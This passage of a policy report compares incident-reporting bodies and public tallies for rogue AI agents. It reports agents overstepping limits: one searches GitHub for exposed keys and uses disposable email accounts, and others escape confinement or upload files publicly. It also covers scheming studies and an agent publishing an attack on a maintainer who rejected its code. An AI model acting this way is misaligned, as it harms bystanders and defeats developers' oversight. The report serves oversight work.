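| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Open since October 2024 | Organisations that choose to | Not public |
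| AI-ISAC | Apparently still a plan | Nobody yet | None |
| Frontier Model Forum | Running, with a sharing agreement since 2025 | Its members, which are large AI developers | Not public |
| US and UK government AI institutes | Running, mainly to test models | No regular reporting channel is known | None known |
| EU AI Office | Receiving reports | Developers of the most capable models | At least two reports, both from OpenAI |
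| California's Office of Emergency Services | Receiving reports since January | Developers, their employees and the public | First summary due in 2027 |

The next table compares them on the six tests, judging by what they have made public.

| Body | All observers? | Confidential? | Common format? | Matches reports? | Checks them? | Warns others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | In principle | No | Yes | News stories only | Editors do | Publicly |
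| OECD's monitor | No | No | Yes | News stories only | Mostly software | Publicly |
| MITRE | In principle | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Its participants |
| AI-ISAC | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Intended |
| Frontier Model Forum | Developers only | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Its members |
| US and UK institutes | No | Yes | No | No | They have the skills | Occasionally |
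| EU AI Office | Developers only | Yes | Yes | Unknown | It can demand information | No known routine |
| California's office | In principle | Yes | A brief form | Unknown | Little power to | No known routine |

A scheme run by MITRE, a nonprofit that manages research centres for the US government, probably comes closest to having the right members. Its launch partners included Microsoft and several large banks. But it deals mainly with attacks on AI systems, such as a hacker tricking a company's chatbot, and it doesn't appear to have published any sighting of a rogue agent.

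The Frontier Model Forum's members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which own the three largest cloud businesses. They could bring their cloud divisions' sightings to the Forum without recruiting any new members. However, they would be sharing customers' data, and the law restricts that more than sharing information about their own models. The Forum also has no members that are banks, and it doesn't include victims such as RubyGems.

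The AI-ISAC would be an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a body through which companies in an industry exchange warnings about hackers. According to Cybersecurity Dive, under President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Department of Homeland Security was to set one up for AI threats, working with the Commerce Department's AI centre and the White House's cyber director. In February 2026, Nick Andersen of the cybersecurity agency CISA described only an "ongoing policy dialogue" and gave no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). There seems to be no later announcement that it has opened.

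*Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the information technology industry's centre, IT-ISAC, argues for using the existing centres, which would be quicker because they already have members and procedures. But banks have one centre, hospitals another and technology companies a third, so somebody would still have to match reports across them.

The US government also has two newer channels. CISA (2025) published a playbook for companies that want to share information about security incidents involving AI systems. The Treasury runs a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle for reports of software flaws found with AI, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. Gold Eagle could have helped to fix the flaws in Artifactory, but someone reporting a flaw doesn't have to mention that a rogue agent found it. FinCEN is also part of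 the Treasury, so one department now receives both banks' reports of suspicious activity and reports of AI-discovered flaws, though nothing public suggests that it compares them.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), leads a task force with experts from the NSA, Homeland Security, Defense and other agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. CAISI could therefore possibly compare companies' reports with secret intelligence, but the task force's job is to test models.

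The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the eight, but its reports come from developers and are not public. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the German wiki incident does not fit cleanly into any of the European code's categories. OpenAI reported it anyway, so the office can receive more than the code requires.

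### What public tallies have managed

Without a clearinghouse, researchers have tried to count incidents from public sources. The largest attempt is *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. It searched the social network X for evidence of "scheming", in which an AI covertly pursues goals that its developers or users do not share. It also counted related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

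The team collected 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, used words suggesting a problem and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A cheap language model removed clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the remaining posts and their screenshots and scored each post from 0 to 9. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or higher, which meant they contained clear evidence that was better explained by scheming or something related than by an ordinary error. The team then merged posts about the same event and removed experiments, which left 698 incidents.

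The top-scoring incident got an 8. An AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a popular programming library, and a volunteer named Scott Shambaugh rejected it. The agent then published a blog post attacking him. Its owner later released its instructions, which contained no request for anything like this. An outside observer could hardly have established that without the owner's help.

Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319, while posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold. So more people talking about scheming does not fully explain the increase. But neither figure measures how many people were using agents, and heavier use could explain much of the rise.

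The total is also uncertain. Of the 698 incidents, 516 got the minimum score of 5, which allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or doubts about credibility. When the team tested the scoring on 52 posts, Claude agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other, but that sample is too small to detect a low error rate. If Claude wrongly passed 0.2% of the 183,420 posts, about 367 of the 895 would be mistakes.

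Bordoloi, a columnist for the website Sify, objected that the study's language was stronger than its data justified. The objection is fair for the word "scheming", since an incident could count without any concealment. It is less persuasive as a reason to ignore the study, because screenshots show people's ordinary use of AI, which laboratory tests cannot.

The method's main weakness for finding a self-sustaining agent is that it needs a user who sees the misbehaviour and posts about it. It would find an agent with no user only if a victim shared evidence. Still, Shaffer Shane and colleagues found many cases that news-based databases miss. The OECD's monitor, for example, puts nearly 700 cases into one record, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), an AI-generated entry about news of the study.

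Hackmageddon's *Rogue AI Agents* (2026) has a narrower focus. The dashboard tracks reported cases of agents that escaped confinement, exceeded their instructions or acted without authorisation. Paolo Passeri, who runs the cybersecurity site, launched it on 8 October and updates it by adding events. It puts the incidents on a timeline and charts them by AI company, agent, technique and way in, and visitors can download the data. It is useful for spotting patterns, but it can include only what someone has already reported, so it has the same gaps as the public record.

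METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents. METR had some access to companies' private information when compiling it, but 18 incidents came from METR's own tests and 24 from public documents, mostly Anthropic's reports on its models. Companies shared the remaining two anonymously. Anthropic supplied 21 of the public cases and OpenAI three, which probably reflects how much each company publishes more than how its models behave. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

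### METR's investigations and OpenAI's framework

Counting sightings doesn't explain why an agent misbehaved. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, METR proposed that outside researchers investigate the most serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would first establish what happened, including whether agents deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in the model's training and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address it.

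METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In the deepest investigations, developers would also retrain models without parts of the data to see what changed. This could take weeks or months, so METR suggests a narrower first report to establish basic facts.

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack fell well short of this, because its investigators could not run the main model or examine how training had produced the behaviour. A clearinghouse would need many more staff and much more access from companies to investigate every serious incident the way METR proposes. Most sightings would need only a quick check of whether two reports describe the same agent.

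On 16 September, OpenAI published a voluntary framework for disclosing cases of misalignment. Fried and Sabin explain that any employee can flag a suspected case, which safety and alignment staff then review. A case ready for disclosure should become public within six business days, and one needing minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, go on a slower track. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to disclose can appeal to senior leaders.

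The framework favours disclosure even when OpenAI is unsure how important an incident is, which improves on how it handled the German wiki. But the slower track covers the cases where outsiders most need a warning. OpenAI says it may issue an early notice before it finishes investigating, and a clearinghouse would have good reason to ask for one every time.

At least three of the first six reports describe behaviour that could have left traces in outsiders' records. In one, a model searched the software site GitHub for exposed access keys and tried to use disposable email accounts. In the others, models uploaded files to public hosting services, which probably wouldn't have found a single upload odd. OpenAI said the six reports covered the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October, about 11 months before the public heard of it.

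### A government collector or an industry one

A government can compel companies to hand over information, while an industry body has to rely on them to volunteer it. The four developers in METR's pilot study shared two incidents anonymously, whereas California's investigators say that OpenAI alone admitted to more than 80 losses of control. The two figures cover different periods and use different definitions, which explains part of the gap, but the gap still suggests that voluntary sharing misses many incidents. Compulsion also has limits, since the investigators say OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents.

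Common Dreams quotes Arnold and Llerena, the lawyers who examined California's reporting law, as writing that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They want a federal body that can demand documents and testimony and work with outside experts such as METR.

Companies may trust such a body less than one of their own. When the Department of Homeland Security revived a council for discussing threats to critical infrastructure, it left out the earlier version's liability protections. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that Errol Weiss, the health industry centre's security chief, said companies had relied on those protections to speak candidly. A developer facing a lawsuit from California would presumably be even more cautious.

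An industry body could also be faster, because one engineer can message another without waiting for a legal deadline. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that an emergency response may need information within hours or minutes, while the European rules allow two to 15 days. But an industry body might keep embarrassing incidents from the public indefinitely. A government might keep them secret too, especially if intelligence agencies were involved, although legislators and courts can sometimes force it to explain itself.

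*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examined nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, including how systems run by regulators differ from those run by other government agencies. American aviation uses both. NASA collects confidential reports from pilots and removes their names, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces the rules. The FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report promptly, but not for crimes or accidents.

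A similar division would suit reports of rogue agents. A body with no power to punish could collect sightings and near misses, while a regulator could compel reports of serious incidents and pass the technical details to that body. Two offices would cost more than one and might disagree over which cases were serious, but a company could report a vague suspicion without sending it directly to a prosecutor.

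American proposals so far focus on developers and the Commerce Department. The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary for AI security in the department, according to CFO Dive. A separate bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran would have developers report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the department, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) had earlier proposed a voluntary national hub where whistleblowers could also report.

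Banks would be the hardest observers to add, because they cannot reveal that they have filed a suspicious activity report. FinCEN could get around this by searching its database for the names and network addresses that a clearinghouse had collected. It could report any match to investigators who are allowed to see the bank's filing, without telling the clearinghouse that the filing existed.
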